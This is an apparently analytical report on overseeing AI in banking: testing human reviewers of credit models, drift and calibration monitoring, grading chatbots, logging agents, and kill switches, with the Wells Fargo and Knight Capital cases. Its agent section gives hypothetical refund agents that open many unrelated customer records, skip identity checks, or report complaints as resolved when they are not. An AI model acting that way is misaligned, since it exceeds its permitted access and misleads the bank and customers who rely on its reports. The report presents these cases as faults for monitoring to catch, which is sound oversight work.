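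### Why the override rate can mislead

An override rate, the share of the model's recommendations that reviewers change, does not show that the reviewers are helping just because it is neither very low nor very high. Managers may still judge reviewers by this rate.

Suppose a lender's model refers 1,000 applications a month to underwriters, recommending approval or decline for each, and 100 of its recommendations are wrong. The underwriters correct 40 of these but also wrongly reverse 45 (5%) of the 900 sound recommendations. Their reviews therefore raise the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 105, yet the override rate of 8.5% (85 in 1,000) looks healthy in a monthly report.

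More generally, let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers fix, and *w* the share of correct recommendations that they reverse. Review reduces errors only if *ce* > *w*(1 − *e*). In this example, *w* would have to be below about 4.4%.

The same reviewers do more damage if the model improves. If the model were wrong on only 50 applications, they would correct 20 and wrongly change about 48 of the other 950 decisions, so errors would rise from 50 to about 78. They might also stop paying attention. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters, argues that better AI gives people less reason to make an effort, so a very good model can produce worse joint results than a mediocre one.

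Counting errors is still not enough, because some cost far more than others. The invented lender loses £5,000 on a default but only £400 of profit when it declines someone who would have repaid. If all 40 corrections prevented defaults and all 45 new errors turned away good customers, the underwriters would save £200,000 and lose £18,000. If instead all the corrections approved good customers and all the new errors approved borrowers who defaulted, they would gain £16,000 and lose £225,000 at the same 8.5% override rate.

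### Better ways to test reviewers

The lender can measure *c* with the planted errors suggested earlier. For example, it could alter the income figure in an old application so that the model's recommendation is wrong, and see whether the underwriter notices. To measure *w*, it also needs test cases in which the recommendation is right. The test cases have to look ordinary, and the software must remove them before the lender sends out any money or letters.

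If the underwriters catch 20 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 40%, give or take about 14 percentage points. The lender could collect 50 results from a whole team in a month or two. A single underwriter who gets four planted errors a month would take about a year to reach 50, so the lender should be slow to judge individuals.

A bank can also test its reviewers without knowing the correct decision in each case. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in US college admissions on whether reviewers' decisions depended on which particular score they saw. The invented lender could give two groups of underwriters copies of the same closed application, one with a score of 6% and the other with 9%. If 80% of the first group and 75% of the second would approve the loan, the underwriters are mostly judging the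 file, but if the figures are 80% and 30%, they are mostly following the score. The result would matter particularly to an EU lender because it bears on whether staff "draw strongly" on the score, which is the legal test from the SCHUFA ruling.

The lender can also have a second underwriter decide a sample of live cases without seeing the score or the first decision. Fifty cases a month at 20 minutes each would take about 17 hours. If the second underwriters disagree with the model on 15% of cases and the first underwriters disagree on only 4%, the score is probably influencing the people who see it. This does not show who is right, so the lender should check the disputed cases against repayment records where it can.

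Those records cover only some overrides. If an underwriter approves a loan the model recommended declining, the lender will eventually know whether the borrower repaid, but if the underwriter declines someone the model would have approved, there is no loan to follow. The lender could learn more by approving a few of those declined applicants at random, as in the earlier test of automatic declines.

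Time per case is easy to collect and can help the lender decide whose work to sample more heavily, but it doesn't prove whether an underwriter was careful. An underwriter who takes 90 seconds on cases that should take 20 minutes is probably not checking payslips, though some cases really are that simple. An underwriter who takes a long time may have been waiting on the phone.

Finally, the lender should compare overrides across groups of customers with similar scores. Suppose the model recommends declining 200 men and 200 women, and underwriters approve 24 of the men but only 12 of the women. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 20. The gap may have a good explanation, such as more men sending in new evidence, but someone independent of the underwriters should read those files.

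### Helping people review well

Some evidence supports the earlier suggestion that underwriters should form a view before seeing the score. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which this order reduced over-reliance. Participants in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), an experiment on loan approvals, also decided without the AI first, a common design in such studies. But the medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave up correct answers even after making their own estimates. Deciding first could also backfire with people like the bankers in the Commission's experiment, who already gave too little weight to good advice. The lender should test this order on some cases and track both *c* and *w*.

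Explanations of the model's output can make people rely on it more, even when it is wrong, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than solving the problem from scratch. "Unstable income" is therefore a poor explanation for an underwriter, who could more easily check "Income fell from £2,600 to £900 in March" against a linked bank statement.

Lighter caseloads should help. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often experts gave up a correct answer, but it made the resulting errors larger. A lender that cut its underwriters' caseload might therefore see the same number of overrides but fewer very bad decisions. The experiment with 2,784 participants also supports the earlier advice to make correcting the model as easy as approving its output.

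Rewarding every disagreement would encourage pointless overrides. The lender could instead score underwriters on the test cases, giving equal credit for catching an error and for leaving a sound recommendation alone. Underwriters would then learn how they were doing within days instead of waiting months for defaults. Professionals interviewed by the Commission's researchers complained about the lack of such feedback, and the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. The professionals also wanted clearer guidance on when to override. A lender could tell its underwriters to override the model when they know a relevant fact that it lacked.

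The lending studies also suggest referring more applicants because of missing information and fewer because of borderline scores. An underwriter might have nothing to add to a complete file with a borderline score of 7%, but could ask an applicant about a gap in their income history. The hypothetical lender could narrow the band of scores it refers and spend the time saved on applicants whose missing information might be obtained with a phone call.

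### The trial that would settle the question

Even the best of these studies are limited, since Costello and colleagues followed real credit for only two months and the Commission's researchers used a game. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) write in *Crediting Humans* that human-in-the-loop arrangements are not well understood empirically, despite their growing role in regulation.

A better trial would assign referred loan applications at random to three groups. In the first, the model's recommendation would stand unless the applicant appealed. In the second, an underwriter would see the recommendation and then decide. In the third, an underwriter would decide first, see the recommendation, and then confirm or change the decision. Each underwriter should work in only one group, because habits from one method could carry over to another. In every group, the lender would also approve a random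 sample of applicants it would otherwise decline, within affordability limits, to find out how many repay.

The trial would mainly measure defaults, profit and how many good applicants were declined, both overall and for different groups of customers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 8%, it would need about 3,200 cases with known outcomes in each arm. At 1,000 referrals a month, that would take more than ten months, because most declined applicants would never get a loan and their outcomes would stay unknown. The lender would then have to wait about another year to see which loans defaulted.

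The trial should also compare the underwriters' early and late decisions, since people may learn a model's weaknesses or stop checking it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design such experiments. Several lenders would need to take part, because one lender's underwriters may be unusually good or have unusually little to add to its model.

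## Whether monitoring finds failures before customers are harmed

A lender that ran such a trial would wait about two years for the result. Meanwhile, it would still be using its model to decide 9,000 applications a month, so it would need monitoring to detect failures. How quickly monitoring detects a fault depends on what the fault changes. A broken data feed can show up within minutes. A model that has begun to underestimate borrowers' risk of default may look normal for most of a year, until they default, and wrongful refusals may never be discovered.

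The invented lender might track these measures:

| Measure | What the lender compares | First useful reading | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Missing, late or implausible values, against a normal day | Minutes to hours | Wrong values that look ordinary |
| Score distribution | Share of applicants in each score band, against the original share | Days to a month | A change in how often people with the same score default |
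| Overrides | How often staff reverse the model, and why | Days to weeks | Errors in cases that staff never open |
| Complaints | Number and subject | Days to months | Harm that customers cannot detect |
| Results by customer group | Approval rates now, default rates later | A month, or longer for small groups | Harm to groups the lender has no data on |
| Early arrears | Missed payments on new loans, against older loans at the same age | About three months | Borrowers who fail later |
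| Accuracy and calibration | Predicted defaults against actual ones | About a year | Every wrongly declined applicant |

### The quickest checks

Checks on incoming data are the fastest form of monitoring. If the lender's software reads annual income as monthly income, an applicant who earns £2,400 a month appears to earn £28,800. A rule that holds any application with a monthly income above £20,000 would stop the first such loan, though the lender would also have to phone the few applicants who really earn that much. But if a data feed leaves out people's second jobs and records £2,100 instead of £2,400, the wrong figure will pass any plausibility check. To find that fault, the lender would have to compare a sample of recorded incomes with payslips.

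Approval rates are also available at once, though changes in small groups take longer to detect. Suppose 500 applicants a month belong to one age group and their approval rate falls from 60% to 54%. Chance is unlikely to explain the fall, because the standard deviation of the monthly rate is about 2.2 percentage points. With 100 applicants a month it is 4.9 points, so chance could easily explain the same fall, and the lender would need five months of data to be equally sure. Faults that affect the smallest groups therefore take the longest to notice. Even a clear fall only gives the lender a reason to read the files, since more applicants with heavy debts may have applied.

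Staff and customers can report faults that no metric was designed to detect. Underwriters' override notes may reveal such a fault within weeks. Complaints are less dependable because customers complain about problems they can see, and a borrower who gets a loan they cannot afford probably doesn't see a problem at first.

### The population stability index

To check whether the spread of scores has changed, lenders commonly use the population stability index (PSI). They divide the scores into bands and compare the share of applicants now in each band with the share when they built the model:

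PSI = the sum over all bands of (current share − original share) × ln(current share ÷ original share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. When a band grows, both factors are positive, and when it shrinks, both are negative, so every change adds to the total. Suppose five bands each held 20% of applicants and now hold 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%:

| Band | Original share | Current share | Difference | ln(current ÷ original) | Contribution |
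|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.693 | 0.069 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | | 0.135 |

By convention, an index below 0.1 needs no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may require rebuilding the model. The lender in the example should therefore investigate, starting with band 5, which accounts for half the total.

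These thresholds have little justification. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces them to a 1994 book by Lewis, who did not tie them to a particular size of shift or to the number of borrowers. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) noted that lenders used them without reference to how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes.

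Chance alone moves the index, and much more in small portfolios. If nothing has changed and the original shares are known exactly, the number of applicants *n* times the index approximately follows a chi-square distribution with *B* − 1 degrees of freedom, where *B* is the number of bands. Its mean is *B* − 1, so chance produces an index of about (*B* − 1)/*n* on average. With ten bands and 50 applicants, that average is 0.18, well inside the range for investigation. With five bands and 10,000 applicants, it is 0.0004.

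In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues, a portfolio of 50 borrowers in ten bands crossed the 0.25 threshold 24% of the time although nothing had changed. With 500 borrowers and a real shift (a true index of 0.1), fewer than one simulation in 1,000 crossed it. They count both results as failures. That seems a little harsh for the second, since the customary rule calls only for an investigation at 0.1, but a lender that acts only at 0.25 would almost always miss the shift.

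The original shares usually come from a sample too, which adds chance variation. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, calculates that with five bands and two equal-sized samples, ignoring this variation can raise the false-alarm rate from an intended 5% to about 31%.

Replacing the thresholds with an ordinary significance test would cause the opposite problem at a large bank, because the test would flag changes too small to matter. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. By one standard test, chance would produce a change this large only 0.15% of the time, but hardly any lender would rebuild a model because of it.

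Potgieter and colleagues propose that the bank first decide how large a shift it can tolerate, such as five percentage points in any band, and then test whether the real shift exceeds that. In the worked example, the first and last bands have each moved by ten points. Somebody still has to choose the limit, but a manager can understand and dispute a limit of five points, which is hard to do with 0.25.

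A lender that tests many inputs must also allow for the number of tests. If it tests 40 inputs every month at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it should expect two false alarms a month. Ba recommends correcting for this with the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The lender ranks the 40 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no more than 5% × *k*/40, where *k* is its rank. It then investigates that input and all those ranked before it. If the tests are independent, false alarms should make up no more than 5% of its findings on average.

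### Movement without harm, and harm without movement

Even a well-calibrated alarm detects only a change in the mix of applicants. Suppose the five bands have default probabilities of 1%, 3%, 5%, 8% and 13%. If each band holds a fifth of applicants, the average is 6%. The shift in the example lowers that average to 4.55% if band 1 is the safest and raises it to 7.45% if band 1 is the riskiest, but the index is 0.135 in both cases.

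*CredWise* (2026) compares real loans from 2007–2016 with later ones. The index for the share of revolving credit limits that borrowers were using rose from 0.097 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018, while the index for annual income stayed below 0.01. By the customary rule, a reading of 0.33 calls for action. But *CredWise* cautions that drift alone does not establish that a model has got worse, and considers it alongside measures of performance and error.

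The data a model relies on can change even when customers' finances have not. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a model that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a warning sign. A new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit record to send out advertisements, so every potential customer now has an extra enquiry and looks riskier.

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that small bands cause another kind of false alarm. The same four-point increase adds 0.064 to the index if a band grows from 1% of applicants to 5%, but only 0.007 if it grows from 20% to 24%. Ba prefers the Jensen–Shannon divergence where some categories are small, because it has an upper limit and still works when a band is empty. It is also less sensitive, so a lender using it would get fewer false alarms but miss more shifts.

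The more dangerous error is for the index to stay still when the model's predictions have become less accurate. Suppose rents and energy bills rise sharply. Applicants report the same incomes and have the same credit histories as before, so their scores barely change and the index stays near zero. But more of them will default, because the same income now leaves less money for loan repayments. This is the other kind of drift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Du Pisanie and colleagues make a similar point about models that predict whether customers in arrears will catch up, which can appear stable while inflation or higher interest rates reduce people's ability to pay.

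Changes in the inputs can also cancel out. If one input pushes scores up and another pushes them down, the average predicted default rate may not move, so the lender should track each input as well as the final score.

### Defaults that come late, or never

The direct test of a lender's predictions is whether borrowers repay. Repayment records can show whether the model ranks people correctly, giving those who default higher probabilities of default than those who repay, and whether it is calibrated, meaning that predicted default rates match actual ones. A model can rank people correctly and still be poorly calibrated. If everyone's true risk is 1.6 times the prediction, applicants are still in the correct order of risk, but someone with a predicted risk of 5% has a true risk of 8%. The invented lender then loses an average of £32 on such a loan instead of earning £130.

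Overall calibration can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the model predicts a 4% risk for each of 1,000 borrowers, and 40 default, as predicted. If 800 of the borrowers belong to one group and 24 of those default, that group's default rate is 3%. The other 200 have 16 defaults, a rate of 8%. The model overstates the first group's risk, so the bank will refuse loans to some members it would otherwise have approved. It also understates the second group's risk, so the bank is lending to people who cannot afford the loans.

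The calibration test needs many customers and enough time for defaults to occur. Among 100 customers with an average default probability of 5%, nine or more would default by chance about 6% of the time, so a test on 100 customers can reveal only a large error.

The invented lender has enough customers to detect a rise in defaults, but it has to wait a year for the outcomes. Suppose it expects 3% of its 6,000 automatic approvals each month to default within a year, or 180 people, and the true rate has risen to 3.6%, or 216. The gap is 2.7 standard deviations, so a single month's loans are enough to reveal it. During the year's wait, the lender makes another 72,000 loans on the same predictions, which will produce about 430 extra defaults. At £5,400 each (the £5,000 loss plus the £400 the lender would have earned), these defaults cost it about £2.3 million, and they leave about 430 people with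 damaged credit records.

Tracking early arrears shortens the wait. Suppose 2% of new loans, or 120 of 6,000, normally have a missed payment within three months. If that number rises to 156, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The lender has then found the problem nine months sooner, when the loans it has already made will lead to about 110 extra defaults rather than 430. The measure is imperfect. Some people miss a first payment because the bank set up their direct debit wrongly, and some who will default in month ten pay on time until then.

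A comparison model can reveal failures even sooner. The FSB's June draft recommends comparing a system's output with another model's when there are too few real outcomes to test against, and says this works best when the other model uses different data or methods. The lender might run a second model that uses only current-account transactions and has no effect on decisions. If the two models normally disagree on 6% of applications, and that figure doubles in the week after the credit bureau changes a field, something has gone wrong with one of them. Unlike early arrears, the comparison covers declined applicants. It does not show which model is at fault, and the disagreement rate might not change if a recession misled both models.

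For declined applicants, the lender can use the small random approvals described earlier. At 30 a month, it would make 180 such loans in six months. About 22 should default within a year if the default risk is 12%, but only about nine if it is 5%. Smaller errors take far longer to find. To have an 80% chance of telling a 10% risk from a 12% one, the lender would need nearly 2,000 loans, which would take five and a half years to make. The risk of applicants far above the cut-off would remain unknown, because lending to them as an experiment would be expensive and unkind to those who could not repay.

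### Grading a chatbot's answers

A chatbot has no equivalent of a loan default rate against which a bank can check its output. The FSB's draft says that generative AI can produce many acceptable answers to the same question, so assessing it takes more human judgement and is harder to automate. It proposes that people periodically spot-check the output for consistency over time. How much those checks can reassure a bank depends on how many answers they cover.

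Suppose a bank's chatbot gives 50,000 answers a day, and staff grade a random 300 of them and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability of drawing 300 good answers is (1 − *p*) to the power of 300, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. So the bank can rule out error rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but the chatbot could still be giving anywhere from zero to about 500 faulty answers a day.

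If graders find no wrong answers in a sample of *n*, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. To lower that limit to 0.1%, or 50 wrong answers a day, the bank would need a sample of about 3,000 answers with no errors. At four minutes each, grading them would take 200 hours, or one day's work for about 29 people. The calculation assumes that graders recognise every wrong answer. If they catch only 80%, the limit from 300 apparently clean answers rises from 1% to about 1.25%.

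The bank can get more from the same effort by grading answers on the subjects where mistakes matter most. If 2,000 of the daily answers are about charges for early repayment, and the bank finds no errors in a sample of 300 of them, it can estimate that at most about 20 a day are wrong. It would then know less about its answers on other subjects.

A second language model that grades all 50,000 answers is better at detecting a change in the error rate than at measuring the rate itself. Suppose it flags 80% of wrong answers (*d*) and 2% of correct ones (*f*), and one day it flags 2.6% of all answers. The true error rate is then (0.026 − *f*)/(*d* − *f*), or about 0.77%, which is about 385 wrong answers. But if the grader actually flags 2.3% of correct answers, the estimate halves to about 190. To estimate *f* to within 0.3 percentage points, people would have to grade about 8,400 correct answers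 themselves.

A sudden rise in flags is much easier to interpret. If a new fault made another 500 answers a day wrong and the grader caught them at its usual rate, the share of answers flagged would rise from 2.6% to about 3.4%. The share normally varies by about 0.07 percentage points a day, so staff would know the same day that something had changed. They should first check that nobody has changed the grader, and would still have to read a sample of the flagged answers to find the cause.

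A change to the AI system may well come from the supplier, perhaps without notice. The FSB's draft would have the bank ask, before buying, how much human oversight the supplier will give new versions. The bank can ask for notice in the contract and record which version produced each answer, but neither helps with a change the supplier does not disclose.

A bank can find some chatbot failures before customers are harmed by running a fixed test every night. The bank writes 200 questions with agreed answers, keeps them secret from the supplier, and puts them to the chatbot each night. If the chatbot normally passes 196 and one morning the figure is 180, staff should look for a change even if nobody has announced one. A drop to 194 could be chance. According to the draft, small differences in wording can greatly change a language model's answer, so the test should include several phrasings of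 the same question. The test will not detect a fault on a subject outside the 200 questions, so the bank has to add questions as its products and its customers' worries change.

### Checking what an agent did on the way

An agent can produce the right result in an unacceptable way. Suppose the refund agent returns the correct £35 to the correct account, but opens 40 other customers' records while looking for similar complaints. An employee who checks the refund will find nothing wrong. The FSB's draft says that assessing an agent means checking whether its actions were appropriate as well as whether it achieved its objective, and calls this an active area of research.

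An agent can get the right result by luck, for example by skipping an identity check for a customer who happens to be genuine. If it skips the check every time, its results will look perfect until a fraudster writes in.

An agent probably makes mistakes along the way more often than it produces wrong results. If it handles each step of a refund correctly 99.5% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it completes a 20-step refund without a mistake only about 90% of the time. If 1% of refunds are for the wrong amount, roughly another 8.5% involve a mistake that didn't affect the amount. At 2,000 refunds a day, that is about 170 cases that a check on results would miss. Many of these mistakes will be trivial, such as opening the wrong page and going back, but some will be unauthorised access to personal data.

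The draft suggests recording an agent's intermediate steps and also how it interprets success, which is easy to overlook. An agent that counts a complaint as resolved when the customer stops writing will report excellent figures even if the problem was never fixed, and a bank that relies on those figures will repeat the error.

Reading such a record takes longer than checking a refund. If it takes 15 minutes instead of five, a daily sample of 50 needs 12.5 hours of staff time. Software can search all the logs, including those staff don't read, for particular actions. If a refund normally requires three customer records, the bank could set an alert for any case in which the agent opens more than ten. The draft treats unusually broad access to records or databases as a possible sign that an agent is going beyond its task. People still need to read a sample, because an agent may open only three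 records every time and still open the wrong ones.

### The fee error at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo used non-AI software to decide whether homeowners who had fallen behind on their mortgages could get a loan modification, a change in the loan's terms that may let the borrower keep the home. One of the software's formulas overstated the attorneys' fees for foreclosure, so some borrowers who qualified for a modification did not get one.

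The bank disclosed the error in August 2018. Fortune (2018) reported that it affected about 625 customers, that the bank had foreclosed on about 400 of them, and that it had set aside $8 million in compensation. The bank then widened its review and found related errors. Wells Fargo's third-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2018), raised the counts to about 870 customers and 545 foreclosures, in cases dating from March 2010 to April 2018.

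The *Consent Order* (2022) from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gives a longer history. According to the order, Wells Fargo learned of the problem in late 2013, reviewed it, and concluded that it did not affect whether borrowers could get modifications. The bank tried to correct the calculation but found in March 2018 that the correction had not worked. By the time of the order, it was paying about $77.2 million for roughly 3,200 mortgage accounts. Wells Fargo agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

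Most of the measures in the lender's table would have had difficulty detecting this fault. The fees were wrong but not absurd, so a test for implausible values might have passed them. The errors went back years, so a stability index that compared 2016 with 2012 would have compared two sets of faulty decisions. Customers had little to complain about because the overstated fees appeared only in the calculation and, as Wells Fargo explained, were never charged. When a borrower lost the home after a refusal, the loss could easily have seemed to confirm that the borrower could not pay.

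A simple monthly check could have exposed the error. An employee could have taken 50 refused applications, replaced the fee in each calculation with the correct one, and rerun the decisions. If one refusal in 20 was wrong, the first month's sample would have had a 92% chance of including at least one wrong refusal. The check would have been even more useful after the attempted repair, when the bank needed to know whether the wrong refusals had stopped.

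US model guidance might not have prompted such a check. The Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 excludes simple arithmetic and fixed-rule software without an underlying statistical, economic or financial theory, and this exclusion probably covers a fee formula. A bank that monitored only the systems it classed as models or AI could miss the next error of this kind, particularly if the formula sat between two models it monitored closely.

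The same order describes a case closer to how banks use AI today. From at least 2011 until October 2016, an automated system at Wells Fargo flagged accounts that might have received fraudulent deposits, for employees to review. When the bank believed a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze all of the customer's accounts, not just the suspect money. Customers lost access to their money for at least two weeks on average. The CFPB says the bank was paying more than $160 million to over a million affected customers. Measuring how accurately the system identified fraud would not have revealed this harm, because the harm came from the freezes. The bank needed to measure how much of customers' money it was holding and for how long.

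### Finding out whether monitoring works in time

Research on monitoring has mostly tested whether alarms work. Potgieter and colleagues measured how often an index detects a shift in simulated portfolios, and du Pisanie and colleagues expressly left out the effect of a shift on predicted defaults. To judge whether monitoring protects customers, a bank would need to know how many people a fault affected before staff stopped it. If the fault affects *r* customers a day, monitoring takes *d* days to find it, and staff take another *s* days to stop it, that number is *r*(*d* + *s*).

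A bank can collect these figures for every real fault, along with who found it first. If customers, journalists or supervisors find most of the serious ones, the monitoring is too slow. But a record of known faults makes the monitoring look better than it is, because it omits faults that nobody has found. Wells Fargo's record might have looked reassuring in 2014, after a review had declared the fee error harmless.

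Planting faults avoids that bias. People who do not run the monitoring would introduce known errors into a copy of the system that receives live data but makes no decisions. They might change the units of one field, load last year's fee list, or make the model stricter towards one small group. They would then measure how long the usual checks took to raise an alert. If the monitoring found 16 of 20 faults within a month, the estimated detection rate would be 80%, though with so few faults the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. The four missed faults would deserve more attention than the detection rate because they could show which customers the monitoring does not protect, such as those wrongly refused if all four faults would cause wrongful refusals.

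The bank must also count false alarms, because a monitor that raised an alert every morning would catch every fault on time, but staff would soon ignore it.

Serious faults are rare, so one bank would learn slowly from its own. Several banks could introduce a new form of monitoring in different business lines at randomly chosen dates, and report how many customers each fault affected before and after the change. A supervisor could pool the results, which would also discourage banks from reporting only their successes.

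Some of the planted faults should be present from the first day of the test, before the monitoring has recorded a baseline. Alarms that detect change will probably miss these faults, as they would have missed the fee formula. The bank would then find out whether anyone still recalculates individual cases from the original documents.

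## Whether a bank can stop the system and keep working

After monitoring finds a fault, customers remain exposed until staff stop the system or work around it. All four views of where human effort should go assume that staff can do one or the other. The bank also needs a fallback, meaning a manual process, simpler model or earlier version that takes over when staff stop the system.

Many US bankers doubt that their banks are ready. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance software, surveyed 230 of them. Asked in which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared, 34% chose kill-switch protocols and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. The American Banker headline *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (2026) adds the two figures together and overstates the result, because the survey asked only for the weakest area and doesn't show how many banks have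 no kill switch. In Grant Thornton's 2026 survey of 950 executives, banks were more likely than any other industry to say that their controls were untested.

### Five ways to restrict a system

Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the FDIC, told American Banker that a mature bank would slow a system down, restrict it and bring people in before stopping it completely, "never a single red button". The invented lender might adopt these rules, in order of severity:

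| Step | Who may order it | How fast it acts | Work in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten limits, such as the total that software may lend in an hour | Shift manager | Minutes | Loans that would break the new limit wait |
| Send more cases to people | Shift manager | Minutes to change the rule, hours or days to find staff | Applications wait in a queue |
| Return to an earlier version | System owner and head of technology | Under an hour, if the old version is ready to run | Unfinished applications start again on the old version |
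| Switch to a simpler model | System owner, under a plan the risk function has approved | Under an hour, if the model is ready to run | Unfinished applications start again, and more of them go to people |
| Shut down | Any manager or engineer on duty | Seconds | Payouts stop, and staff check every unfinished application |

Junior staff can order a shutdown under these rules, but only the system owner and the risk function together can end one. An unnecessary stop at 3 a.m. delays the lender's work by a few hours, while waiting for an executive to wake up could do far more harm. Corporate Compliance Insights argues that a bank must decide before an incident who has this authority. The lender should also promise in writing not to punish anyone for a reasonable stop that proves unnecessary, or staff will hesitate to order one.

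Staff do not have to try the steps in order. If money is leaving every second, they should shut the system down and look for the cause afterwards. With a slower fault, the right step depends on the cause. Returning to an earlier version, or "rollback", fixes a mistake in the new version, but it won't help with a credit bureau's faulty data if the old version reads the same field.

### An agent halted halfway

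An agent may be in the middle of a task when staff stop it. Suppose the invented bank's refund agent has to pay a customer £35 and then mark the complaint as settled. If staff stop the agent between those two steps, the customer has the money but the file still shows a refund due, so the agent may pay again after a restart.

If the gap between the steps lasts two seconds and the agent makes its usual 2,000 refunds in ten hours, a stop at a random moment has about an 11% chance of falling in the gap. If a fault has sped the agent up to ten refunds a second, about 20 refunds will be in the gap whenever staff stop it.

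The bank can prevent double payments by giving each refund a unique reference before paying it and having the payment system reject any second payment with that reference. Before restarting the agent, staff should also compare the payment system's records with the complaint files. According to the FSB's draft, records of an agent's intermediate steps can make kill switches easier to use.

The switch should cut the agent's access to the payment system. It also has to cancel payments already waiting in the queue, or they will go out after the agent has stopped. When there is no emergency, the bank can let the agent finish its current refund and give it no new ones.

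### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because it could not quickly stop a faulty trading system. The system was conventional software, not AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail.

Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. To prepare for a new trading programme, Knight had to install new code on the eight servers that did this. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician did not install the code on one of the servers, and nobody checked the work.

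The new code reused a marker in each order that had once switched on Power Peg, and still did on the eighth server. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, and Power Peg now kept trading after the order was filled.

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m., when an internal system started emailing staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

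When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight did have automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, so it knew how to build them.

Knight had no procedure for such an incident. Its engineers searched for the cause while the system kept trading, then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The old version left on those servers still included Power Peg, and had been harmless only while no customer's order carried the marker. Orders with the marker now activated Power Peg there too.

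In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, losing an average of over $10 million a minute. If the losses had built up evenly, which is a simplification, disconnecting the system after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million. The SEC said that a second person checking the installation could have found the missed server, and that Knight's engineers needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

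### What trading rules require

The SEC already had a rule meant to prevent this. Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to US markets to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits. The controls must also block orders whose price or size looks wrong, or that seem to repeat earlier ones. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

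In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply. When Knight first assessed its controls, staff mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked. Staff did not consider what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

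The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) also requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, and to identify the algorithm behind each order. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must disable itself until a designated employee turns it back on. Monitoring software must raise alerts within five seconds. The firm must test its continuity plans every year, and check that staff with enough authority can reach each other outside trading hours.

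ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's securities regulator, requires that a firm be able to withdraw all its orders, or any group of them, with one decision. It does not require one button for every system.

A bank could apply much of this to its refund agent. Software can total refunds and count repeats, as it can with trades, and the bank can cancel refunds it has not yet sent. These controls suit lending and customer service less well. A wrongly declined loan looks like any other decline and breaks no limit, unlike an order to sell 50 times the usual number of shares. A five-second alert is little use for a lending error that takes a year to show up in defaults. In customer service, a bank cannot withdraw a wrong answer once the customer has acted on it.

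A bank can't suspend its operations for a day as easily as a trading firm can, because its customers still need to make payments such as rent. A trading firm that cancels its orders can usually stay out of the market for a day, although it still has to manage the shares it holds.

### When 500 applications need a person

A hypothetical lender receives 500 loan applications each working day. Its model decides 450, and its underwriters decide the other 50, which takes all their time. If the lender shuts the model down, the backlog grows by 450 applications a day and reaches 2,250 after five working days. At 50 decisions a day, the underwriters would need 45 working days to get through those applications, so the next person to apply could wait nine weeks.

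More generally, if *A* applications arrive each day, fallback software decides a share *s* of them, and the usual underwriters and reserve staff can decide *C* and *R*, the backlog grows by *A*(1 − *s*) − *C* − *R* a day. Suppose a simpler model can safely decide 60% of applications. The lender has also trained ten employees from other teams, who take 30 minutes per case and so decide 15 a day each:

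| Fallback | Cases needing a person each day | Cases people can decide each day | Backlog after five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual underwriters only | 500 | 50 | 2,250 |
| Underwriters and reserve staff | 500 | 200 | 1,500 |
| Simpler model and underwriters | 200 | 50 | 750 |
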